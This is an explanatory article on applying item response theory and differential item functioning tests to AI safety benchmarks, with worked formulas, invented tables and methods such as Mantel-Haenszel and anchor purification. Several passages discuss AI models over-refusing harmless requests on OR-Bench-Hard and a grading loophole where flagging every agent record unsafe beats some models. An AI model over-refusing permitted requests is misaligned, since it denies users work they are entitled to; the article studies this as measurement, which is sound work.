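# Differential item functioning of safety items in AI benchmarks

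## Benchmark items, pooled results and item response theory

Differential item functioning analysis is a family of statistical methods from educational testing for finding test questions on which people of equal ability have different chances of success. An example is an arithmetic problem whose solution depends on a word that one group of pupils has never met. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to large language models, with the models as test-takers and the questions drawn from a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that evaluators give to many models and score by the same rule. An item is one prompt with its scoring rule. A safety item is one whose score reflects safety, for example whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack.

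The methods test whether a model, or a group of models, handles certain safety-critical prompts better or worse than its ability predicts. Safety benchmarks typically publish an average, which cannot show this. For example, HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, runs each model through five safety benchmarks and reports a single normalised mean. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with the same total can still differ sharply on one kind of behaviour.

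Safety benchmarks can rank the same models very differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score, 0.89 out of 1, on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful multi-step tasks. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of what an agent did and picks out the unsafe ones, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of the 18. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31 on AgentHarm and recognised 61% of the harmless records. Averaging the two results gives 0.465 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, which hides how much the models differ on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues do not count the disagreement against any of the benchmarks, because they target different behaviours, but it does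 mean that a score on one cannot stand in for a score on another.

*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a partial remedy that works on whole benchmarks. The method computes a general capabilities score for each model from tests such as MMLU (exam-style knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), then correlates it with the models' scores on a safety benchmark. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures general capability. But both scores combine results from many items, so a dozen prompts on which one developer's models fail unexpectedly would barely change the correlation, and finding those prompts requires item-by-item data.

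### The response matrix

Such data form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats this table as the end product of every evaluation. In the simplest version, each cell holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The table below is an invented example with five models and four harmful requests, where a pass means the model refused. Items 1 and 2 state the request bluntly, while items 3 and 4 place it within a longer story.

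| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Item's pass rate | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | |

Models C and D both score 50%. C passes the two items that most models pass and fails the two that most models fail, as one would expect of a middling model. D fails item 2 but passes item 4, which only the strongest model also passes. Four items are far too few to show whether D's pattern is more than luck, but if only the average is reported, no one can check.

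The bottom row reflects both how hard each item is and which models were tested. If an evaluator had tested only A, B and C, item 3 would have a pass rate of 67%. With only C, D and E, the same prompt would have a pass rate of 0%.

Real response matrices have the same problem. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that grows over time, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but Stanford AIMS Lab notes that only 88.8% of the cells are filled, because older models were tested only on the earlier problems. The pass rates on later problems therefore come from newer and generally stronger models. On HELM Safety, three of the four datasets that plausibly test refusal of harmful requests have mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. The fourth is HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests with a mean pass rate of 0.67. Stewart and colleagues call the three easy datasets saturated, but only relative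 to this pool of models, since the same prompts might still separate weaker ones.

### Ability, difficulty and the three formulas

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimates each test-taker's standing and each item's properties together, treating a pass rate as the result of both. Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Allan Birnbaum developed it for human tests from the 1950s onwards, and it plays a large part in exams such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. Lalor, Wu and Yu brought it to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), using answers from human crowd workers. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), by the same three researchers, replaced the crowd workers with neural networks. Vania, Htut and colleagues used 18 language models to compare 29 datasets in *Comparing Test Sets with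 Item Response Theory* (2021). The method reached safety benchmarks in 2026.

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a given model passes a given item. The model's ability, θ (theta), is its position on the scale that the items measure, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The notation exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. P depends only on the difference between θ and b. When they are equal, P is 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it.

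The scale is measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). In the Rasch model, these log odds equal θ − b. An AI model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of passing.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

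Discrimination sets how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a model of ability 1 has a(θ − b) = 0.75, so P is about 0.68. A model of ability 0 has a(θ − b) = −0.75, so P is about 0.32. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the same two models would have chances of 0.56 and 0.44, and the item would hardly distinguish between them.

This also explains why the pass rates shift in the invented table. A pool of models at ability 1 would pass the worked item 68% of the time and a pool at ability 0 would pass it 32% of the time, even though a and b are the same for both.

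The three-parameter model allows for lucky passes:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the guessing parameter, the chance of passing the item even at very low ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it should be near 0.25. With c = 0.25, the chances in the worked case rise to 0.76 and 0.49. The meaning of difficulty also changes slightly, because the chance of passing at θ = b is now the midpoint between c and 1, which is 0.625 here, rather than 0.5.

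Most of the evidence on which of the three models suits safety items comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which collected responses from up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark, the items' estimated discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten, and a statistical test rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. However, the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight by BIC, a common criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and use the two-parameter model throughout, as do Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

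HarmBench is the exception where a guessing parameter seems to help, even though models don't guess when they refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge gives models a minimum chance of passing some items, much as guessing would. Stewart and colleagues, working with 81 models, also found that the three-parameter model predicted withheld HarmBench results much better than the two-parameter model did. Versions with several abilities instead of one predicted them better still, so some of the apparent guessing may come from items that measure different things.

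The choice of model also matters for averages. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that a plain count of passes keeps all the information about ability in the responses only if the Rasch model holds. Under the two-parameter model, a pass on a highly discriminating item is stronger evidence of ability than a pass on a weakly discriminating one, but a plain average gives both the same weight.

None of the formulas needs human ratings of the items. Software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the response matrix by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable, usually with prior assumptions that keep the estimates from becoming extreme. Items that every model passes or every model fails don't help with this estimation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such items, along with unanswered ones, which reduced the set from 5,255 items to 5,067.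 The precision of the remaining difficulty estimates depends on the number of models and how widely their abilities vary.

Basic item response models rest on two assumptions. The first is that a single ability drives the responses, and the second is that, once that ability is fixed, passing one item does not change the probability of passing another. Items that share a passage or a prompt template can easily violate the second assumption.

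### The zero point and the unit

The zero and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary. Adding 3 to every ability and difficulty leaves each gap θ − b, and so each prediction, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. In the worked case, ability 2, difficulty 1 and discrimination 0.75 still give 0.68.

Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the average ability of the model pool (the models whose results go into the fit) to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the population used for the estimates, as Lalor and colleagues explained for their human crowd. An ability of 0 means average for that population, not an absence of ability. An ability of 1 may not represent the same level in two different pools unless analysts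 link the two scales.

### What a pass means on a safety item

On a mathematics benchmark a pass is a correct answer. Safety benchmarks reward different and partly opposed responses.

| Kind of item | Response scored as a pass | Example | What a higher θ means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refusal | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench | Refuses more readily |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | An answer | OR-Bench-Hard | Refuses less readily |
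| Question that tests truthfulness | A truthful answer | TruthfulQA | Gives fewer false answers |
| Question on hazardous knowledge | A wrong answer | WMDP | Shows less hazardous knowledge |

The bottom row is the most unusual because Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as the unsafe response. Their items come from the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security that serves as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A model without the relevant knowledge will still answer a four-option question correctly about a quarter of the time, so its chance of a "pass" levels off at about 0.75. The three-parameter formula can't represent this because it allows for a minimum probability above 0 but not a maximum below 1.

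Refusing harmful requests trades off against answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would pass every item in the top row of the table and fail every item in the row beneath it. Real models show a milder form of this. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, while both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Differences between models therefore partly cancel out in an average over all three benchmarks. R-Judge has a related loophole. Wang and colleagues calculated that labelling every record "unsafe" earns 0.690 on its headline measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results achieved.

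The analysis also requires each free-text reply to be scored as 1 or 0. On HELM Safety, two language models grade each HarmBench reply on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues count a reply as a pass only if both give it full marks. A reply that falls just short therefore gets the same 0 as one that fully complies with the harmful request. This scoring keeps the formulas simple but discards all information about how bad a failure was.

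"Ability" is an awkward word for what refusal items measure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Refusal is mainly a propensity, because almost any chat model can produce a sentence declining to help, and training shapes how often it does so. Spagliardi and colleagues keep the phrase "latent safety ability" but describe it as a summary of safety-aligned behaviour, not of correctness. Two models with the same θ on refusal items are about equally strict, but one may be far better at mathematics.

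Skill still has some effect on safety results, since a model can also pass a safety item because it is unable to produce the harmful output. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which evaluators may judge worse than the much older GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

A deeper objection to using these formulas for tendencies at all is that, in each one, the chance of a pass only rises with θ. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for many tendencies, both too much and too little do harm. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but an agent that is too cautious or too reckless can miss it. The paper replaces the rising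 curve with the product of a rising and a falling curve, so that the chance of success peaks inside a band.

The objection has less force for plain refusal items, because a stricter model should do better on a harmful request at every point of the scale. A stricter model should likewise do worse on harmless requests, so the objection is also weaker there if the analyst fits those items separately or flips their direction. It has more force for items where the best reply is partial, such as a medical question that calls for general information but not a dose. A very strict model and a very lax model can both fail such an item, and a single rising curve cannot represent that.

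## What differential item functioning is and how items are flagged

The formulas above give each item one curve, and that curve applies to every model in the pool. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when different groups of models need different curves. In symbols, an item is free of DIF if

P(pass | θ, reference group) = P(pass | θ, focal group) for every θ

where the vertical bar means "given". The focal group is the one the analyst is concerned about, and the reference group is the standard of comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, put the same condition in terms of independence: once ability is fixed, knowing a test-taker's group should not help to predict the response.

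In school tests, the groups usually differ in sex, ethnicity or first language. For language models, the groups can be models from two developers, or closed models and open-weight ones (those that anyone can download). Swapping the reference and focal labels only reverses the sign of every result.

### Impact and unfairness

A gap in raw pass rates is not DIF. If one developer's models are stricter overall, they will refuse nearly every harmful request more often, but a single set of curves can still describe all the models. Psychometricians call such a difference in average ability "impact". Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, summed up how to separate the two as the need to "compare the comparable".

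Comparing two groups' total scores can be misleading about whether any question has DIF. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, gives two examples. On a 20-question physiology test, men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, yet three methods found no DIF in any question. In a simulated test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the two groups had the same distribution of total scores, but two of the 20 questions had DIF.

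An item can show DIF without being unfair. The tutorial describes a question on childhood illnesses in a Czech medical school's admission test, on which women did better than men of equal overall score. Content experts attributed this to women in the country spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Similarly, if a developer trains its models especially hard to refuse requests about nerve agents, items on that topic may show DIF in those models' favour, and it would be right for the benchmark scores to reflect the difference. A test can also be unfair without any DIF. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, gives the example of groups that had unequal opportunities to learn the material.

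### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The table below shows two invented items. The first item has a discrimination of 1 for both groups, but its difficulty is 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group. The second has a difficulty of 0 for both groups, but its discrimination is 1.5 for the reference group and 0.5 for the focal group.

| Ability θ | Item 1, reference | Item 1, focal | Item 2, reference | Item 2, focal |
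|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 14% | 18% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 82% | 62% |

Item 1 has uniform DIF because the focal group is 0.8 logits worse at every ability. The gap in percentage points still varies, from 13 to 19 in the table, because a logit corresponds to fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%. Item 2 has non-uniform DIF because its gap in logits changes with ability, and in this case the gap also changes sign. If these were refusal items, lax models in the focal group would refuse item 2 more often than equally lax reference models, while strict models in the focal group would refuse it less often than equally strict reference models.

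Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe uniform and non-uniform DIF with one formula. At ability θ, the focal group's log odds of passing the item minus the reference group's equal δ + γθ. DIF is uniform if γ is zero and δ is not, and non-uniform if γ is not zero. Non-uniform DIF can still favour the same group at every ability found among real test-takers, because the two groups' curves may cross only outside that range.

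### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The most widely used test for DIF comes from medical statistics, where Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test questions. The method uses only counts and does not require a response curve.

The analyst starts by sorting the models into bands of similar ability, usually by total score. Within each band, the analyst then counts how many models in each group passed the item and how many failed. Suppose there are 40 models in two bands:

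| Ability band | Reference passes | Reference fails | Focal passes | Focal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The next step combines the bands into one common odds ratio. Write A and B for the reference group's passes and fails in a band, C and D for the focal group's, and N for the number of models in the band. The ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

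where Σ means a sum over the bands. The numerator is 42/20 + 27/20 = 3.45 and the denominator is 12/20 + 7/20 = 0.95, so α is about 3.6. At equal ability, the reference group's odds of passing are 3.6 times the focal group's. An item without DIF would have a ratio near 1.

A significance test then estimates how likely a gap this large would be by chance. The two groups are the same size, so if there is no DIF, the reference group is expected to have half the passes in each band, which is 4.5 of the nine in the low band and 8 of the 16 in the high band. It has 15 passes against an expected total of 12.5, a surplus of 2.5. The usual formula subtracts 0.5 from the surplus as a continuity correction, because counts are whole numbers but the chi-square distribution is continuous, and then squares the result to get 4.

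The last ingredient is the variance, which for each band is

(reference total × focal total × passes × fails) / (N² × (N − 1))

This comes to 1.30 for the low band and 0.84 for the high band. Dividing 4 by their sum, 2.14, gives a chi-square of about 1.9. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the result is not significant. With no DIF, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in six. With the same proportions and 80 models instead of 40, the statistic would be about 4.8, above the threshold. Pool size is therefore a serious concern for AI benchmarks, which rarely have hundreds of test-takers.

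The test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose the reference group passes 2 out of 10 in the low band and 8 out of 10 in the high band, while the focal group passes 4 out of 10 in the low band and 6 out of 10 in the high band. The odds ratio is 0.375 in the low band and 2.67 in the high band, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

If bands are wide and one group is stronger on average, its members will tend to sit higher within each band, and some of the impact will look like DIF. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer models in each. Stewart and colleagues used only three bands when they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic.

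SIBTEST, a related method, averages the gap in pass rates, rather than the odds ratio, across bands. Wallin and Huang note that it can also test a bundle of items together. This could suit safety benchmarks, where an analyst may care more about the cybercrime prompts as a group than about any one of them.

### Effect sizes

With enough test-takers, even trivial DIF becomes significant, so analysts also report its size. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE and the TOEFL, converts the common odds ratio to a scale called delta:

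Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

A negative delta means the item disadvantages the focal group, because the odds ratio here has the reference group's odds in the numerator. One logit equals 2.35 delta units. ETS sorts items into three classes, and the table gives the boundaries in several units.

| Class | Size of delta | Size in logits | Odds ratio | Focal pass rate where the reference rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
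| A, negligible | Below 1 | Below 0.43 | Below 1.53 | Above 39% |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 0.43 to 0.64 | 1.53 to 1.89 | 35% to 39% |
| C, large | 1.5 or more | 0.64 or more | 1.89 or more | 35% or less |

An item's class depends on both the size of delta and its statistical significance. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a software manual, states that class B also requires delta to differ significantly from 0, and class C requires it to be significantly larger than 1. The worked item has a delta of −3.0, twice the boundary for large DIF, but it is in class A because the result is not significant.

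Software does not always apply the full rule. In AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), part of a code library for AI measurement, the DIF function flags any item whose delta has an absolute value above 1, without testing for significance. It would flag the worked item if given the same two bands. It also puts the focal group's odds in the numerator of the odds ratio, which reverses the usual sign of delta. If every focal model passes an item, the function sets the odds ratio to 1, so it can't flag the item however often reference models fail it. This could easily happen with safety items that have pass rates above 90%.

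Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, tested the common effect-size measures on simulated data from 1,008 settings. With samples of 200 or fewer, the tests wrongly flagged about 5% of the items without differential item functioning, as designed, but four in five of those false flags were classified as large effects, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. A large effect size is therefore little protection against a false flag when the sample is small.

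The choice of measure also affected accuracy in the simulation. For uniform DIF, delta classified about 59% of items correctly. A popular measure for logistic regression, based on the change in R², classified only 27% correctly with its standard cut-offs of 0.035 and 0.07. Cichrová and colleagues propose cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.021 instead, which raised the figure to 63%.

Even large DIF on a few items may barely change a benchmark's average score. If a group's chance of passing drops by 19 percentage points on 13 of 398 items, its expected score falls by about 2.5 items, or 0.6 of a percentage point. If DIF favors the group on some items and disadvantages it on others, the effects can cancel out entirely.

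### Logistic regression

Sorting models into bands discards information about ability. Logistic regression keeps ability continuous and fits a separate equation for each item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The coefficient β₁ describes how the log odds of a pass rise with ability. The item has uniform DIF if β₂ differs from zero and β₃ is zero. It has non-uniform DIF if β₃ differs from zero, because the effect of ability then depends on the group.

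The analyst first fits the equation with ability alone, then adds the group, then adds the interaction between ability and group, and checks whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. Briggs gives an example of 755 female and 745 male pupils who took a 31-question mathematics test. On question 20, 16% of the girls and 28% of the boys answered correctly. Adding the group improved the fit by a chi-square of 18.5, far above the threshold of 3.84, while adding the interaction improved it by only 0.002. The question therefore shows uniform DIF against the girls. Question 8 also had a raw gap in the boys' favour, of almost eight percentage points, but the Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares pupils with similar total scores, found no significant DIF.

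Logistic regression also has weaknesses. It treats the ability estimate as exact and assumes that log odds rise linearly with ability. It also breaks down in small groups, where the estimate of β₂ can become infinite if every focal model passes an item. Stewart and colleagues used a ridge penalty, which pulls extreme coefficients towards zero, to prevent this. They left out the interaction term, so their equation, like the Mantel-Haenszel test they used alongside it, was poor at detecting non-uniform DIF.

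### Comparing item parameters between groups

The third approach uses item response theory to estimate the item's curve separately for each group:

Reference group: ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_R(θ − b_R)

Focal group: ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_F(θ − b_F)

An item has no DIF if a_R = a_F and b_R = b_F. A likelihood-ratio test fits the data once with equal parameters and once with separate ones, then checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain. A Wald test instead divides the estimated difference by its standard error. Unlike logistic regression, this approach estimates ability and item parameters together, so it can account for uncertainty in ability. If the two discriminations are equal, the area between the two groups' curves is the difference in difficulty.

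Comparing only the difficulties will miss the DIF in item 2 in the table of invented items, because its difficulty is 0 for both groups. The Rasch model can't represent that DIF either, because it gives every item the same discrimination.

The approach also needs a lot of data. *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 test-takers per group for the three-parameter model. Stewart and colleagues chose the simpler tests partly because nobody had shown that group-specific estimates are adequate with groups of 21 and 11 models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) nevertheless applied the approach to language models, comparing the difficulty of the same mathematics problems in English and in ten other languages. On average, 48% of the problems showed significant DIF, with a mean shift of 1.14 logits.

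Item difficulties estimated separately for each group can be compared only if the two scales share a zero point and a unit. The zero of the ability scale is arbitrary. Suppose the focal group's average ability is half a logit higher than the reference group's. If the analyst fits each group separately and sets each average to 0, every item will look half a logit easier for the focal group, even if no item has DIF.

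### Why DIF is relative

Finding that shared zero point is the hardest part of the analysis, because the responses alone can't supply it. Wallin and Huang show this by adding a constant c to every ability in the focal group and subtracting a × c from each item's DIF effect:

θ* = θ + c and δ* = δ − a × c

If a group's ability and the difficulty of the items for that group are both higher, by the same amount, than the analyst thought, each predicted probability stays the same, and so does the expected pattern of passes and fails.

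Matching models on total score implicitly assumes that DIF averages out to zero across the benchmark. Suppose that half the items are 1 logit harder for the focal group and the rest are equally hard for both groups. The benchmark is then half a logit harder on average for the focal group, so a focal model needs about half a logit more ability to reach the same total as a reference model. Among models with equal totals, focal models therefore look about half a logit worse on the affected items and about half a logit better on the others. As a result, the unaffected items appear to favour the focal group, and the real DIF appears to be about half its true size.

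If all the items are 1 logit harder for the focal group, a DIF analysis that matches on total score flags none of them. A focal model needs 1 logit more ability than a reference model to reach the same total, and this cancels the disadvantage on every item. The whole difference shows up as impact. A DIF analysis that matched on refusal scores would therefore flag nothing for a developer whose models were equally lax on every harmful request. It can only find items on which a group does worse or better than its results on the other items would predict. Matching on something outside the safety items, such as general capability, would give a different result.

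### Anchors and purification

The classical solution is a set of anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be free of DIF and uses to put both groups on one scale. The analyst can then estimate the other items' DIF correctly if that assumption holds, but if it doesn't, the error spreads to every other item. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five Rasch items whose true DIF effects, in logits in the focal group's favour, are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows how the same data look under different rules for setting the zero point. The second row follows Wallin and Huang's example, and the third applies the same arithmetic to another common rule.

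| Rule for the zero point | Items 1–3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in focal group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 as anchors (correct) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Effects average zero | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 |
| Median effect is zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the three items without DIF appear to have large DIF against the focal group, while the item with the most DIF appears to have none. No statistic calculated from the responses can distinguish the four rows.

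For most safety benchmarks, nobody knows in advance which items are free of differential item functioning, so analysts try to find anchor items in the data. The usual method is iterative purification. Briggs describes one version, lordif, which starts by fitting a single item response model to all test-takers and estimating each one's ability. It then runs the logistic regression test on every item. Flagged items get separate parameters for each group, while unflagged items keep common parameters and act as anchors. The program re-estimates ability with these parameters and repeats the tests until two rounds in a row flag the same items.

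Purification works best when few items have DIF, but even then some contamination can remain. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, only 5% or 10% of items had DIF, yet with 10,000 test-takers and strong DIF, the tests wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean items, though the effect sizes of these false flags were negligible. Chen and colleagues warn that several DIF items can hide one another (masking) or make clean items appear to have DIF (swamping). In the half-and-half case above, every item starts out about half a logit from zero, so chance may decide which half the procedure removes. The procedure can settle on a stable set of anchors even when some of those anchors have DIF.

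The p-values from purification are also unreliable. The procedure uses the same responses to choose the anchors and to test the remaining items, but calculates the final p-values as if the anchors had been known from the start.

Newer methods, such as lasso estimation, need no known anchors. Lasso estimation gives every item its own DIF effect and penalises the sum of the effects' absolute sizes. The penalty pushes small effects to exactly zero, and the items with zero effects serve as anchors. The result depends on the strength of the penalty, and the method, like purification, does not by itself produce valid p-values.

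Chen and colleagues instead choose, from the equivalent zero points, the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. For Rasch items this sets the median effect to zero, which gives the correct answer in the last row of the table. They then derive confidence intervals and p-values that do not require the analyst to name any anchors.

These methods assume that most items are clean, rather than that particular items are. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed without some such assumption. If 40% of the items are 1 logit harder for the focal group, the median rule finds the right zero point. If 60% are harder, the rule sets the zero point at those items and flags the clean 40% as too easy. At 50%, every zero point between the two clusters gives the same sum of absolute deviations, so the rule doesn't determine a single answer. The 48%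 of mathematics problems flagged across languages is close enough to half to be a concern.

A more modest approach is to compare items in pairs. In the five-item example, item 5 favours the focal group by 0.2 logits more than item 4 does under every rule in the table, because such differences don't depend on the zero point. But they can't show which item of a pair is responsible, and if both items have equal DIF, the difference is zero and the DIF goes undetected.

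### Testing hundreds of items

At a 5% significance level, a test flags about one in twenty items without DIF. Stewart and colleagues analyzed 398 usable HarmBench items, so if none had DIF, the test would still flag about 20 by chance, and the probability of no false flags would be close to zero.

There are two common ways to deal with this. Family-wise error control keeps the probability of even one false flag across all items below 5%. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an item on HarmBench would need a p-value below about 0.00013. False discovery rate control is more lenient and is meant to keep the expected share of false flags among all flags below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Checking Equity* recommends, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 5% × rank / number of tests.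 It then finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold and flags that item and all those ranked before it. On HarmBench, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value would be about 0.0013.

The more lenient rule makes sense for a first screen that experts will review, since missing an item is worse than reading one unnecessarily. The stricter rule is necessary for a public claim that one developer's models fail on a particular prompt.

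Stewart and colleagues obtained their family-wise cut-off by simulation. They fitted an item response model with no DIF, used it to generate 5,000 artificial response matrices with the real group labels, and ran the Mantel-Haenszel analysis on each. They recorded the largest absolute log odds ratio in each matrix and set the cut-off at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceeded. An item in the real data that exceeds this cut-off is therefore unlikely to do so by chance. They flagged 13 items between OpenAI and Anthropic models with this cut-off, compared with 94 when each item had its own 5% cut-off.

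This method accounts for the small groups and coarse bands because the artificial data have them too. It probably misses some real DIF, though, because the log odds ratio varies most by chance on items that nearly all models pass or fail, and those items may raise the cut-off for all the others. Dividing each ratio by its standard error would reduce this problem. The method can also flag items that have no DIF, because the simulation treats models as independent test-takers. Models from one developer share training methods and data, so real groups can differ by more than the simulation allows.

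### False DIF from a wrong response curve

Correct anchors and strict error control do not help if the formula for the response curve is wrong. Suppose that every model, whatever its group, has the same curve with a guessing parameter of 0.25:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−θ))

The item has no DIF. Suppose that the focal group's abilities lie between −2 and −1, that the reference group's lie between 1 and 2, and that the analyst fits the two-parameter model, which has no guessing parameter. Across these ranges, the chance of a pass rises from 34% to 45% (0.47 logits) in the focal group and from 80% to 91% (0.94 logits) in the reference group. The analyst will estimate a discrimination about twice as high for the reference group and wrongly report non-uniform DIF.

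The groups cover different parts of the same curve, so the wrong formula fits each part with different parameters. This is a realistic concern for refusal items because there are signs of a guessing parameter on HarmBench.

Huang, Bolt and Lyu (2024), in *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF in TIMSS*, an international test of mathematics and science, studied curves that rise unevenly. They took the two-parameter formula and raised it to a power ξ:

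P = [1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))]^ξ

A power above 1 suits questions where a test-taker must get several steps right, since the chance of passing all of them is the product of the chances of passing each. One simulation included 20 countries with 10,000 pupils each and average abilities from −1.8 to 1.8. One item had a power of 15, with identical parameters in every country. DIF was measured as the average squared gap between the curves of the strongest and weakest countries, multiplied by 100, and a value of 0.8 counts as large. The item's DIF was 0.817 under the two-parameter model but only 0.007 under the correct formula.

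In real TIMSS data, choosing a suitable power for an item at least halved the measured DIF for up to half of the mathematics questions. The two formulas fitted the data almost equally well, so a standard check of fit would not have shown which was right. Safety scoring can create similar curves. When a pass requires full marks from two judges, as in the analysis by Stewart and colleagues, the probability of passing is the product of the probabilities that each judge gives full marks, provided the judges err independently. The effect will be small if they nearly always agree.

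The Mantel-Haenszel test can flag clean items even though it assumes no particular item curve. It matches AI models on total score, which is exact only under the Rasch model, where two AI models with the same total have the same chance of passing a given item, whatever their true abilities. If items vary in discrimination, the abler of two AI models with equal totals will tend to have passed more of the highly discriminating items and fewer of the others. Clean items can then appear to have DIF when one group is abler on average. Discrimination varies widely across items on safety benchmarks, so this is a risk whenever the groups differ much in average ability.

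Analysts can check each flagged item by refitting it with other plausible curves, such as one with a guessing parameter or a different power. If the flag disappears under one of them, we can't tell from the data whether the item has DIF or the original formula was badly chosen. Huang and colleagues also read the questions to see whether the better curve made sense. For one flagged mathematics question, a power of 15 cut the measured DIF by about 90%. The question asked pupils to list every number that met a condition, so a single omission made the whole answer wrong.

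## Equal at what: matching on general capability or on safety

A DIF analysis compares models of equal ability, so the analyst must first decide which ability to use. Capability matching uses general capability, estimated from ordinary items such as mathematics problems and exam questions, to test whether equally capable models do equally well on safety items. Safety matching uses the models' overall results on the safety items to test whether models with equal overall results also do equally well on each item. Both methods use the same formulas, and only the meaning of θ changes. They are easy to confuse because an evaluator using either one could report that a model does "worse than its ability predicts".

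### One model under both kinds of matching

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 300 harmful requests, 100 on each of three topics. The table compares the new model's refusals with the averages for two sets of other models. All the numbers are invented.

| Topic | New model | Equally capable models | Models with the same total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 50 | 73 | 50 |
| Weapons | 88 | 88 | 73 |
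| Harassment | 35 | 73 | 50 |
| Total | 173 | 234 | 173 |

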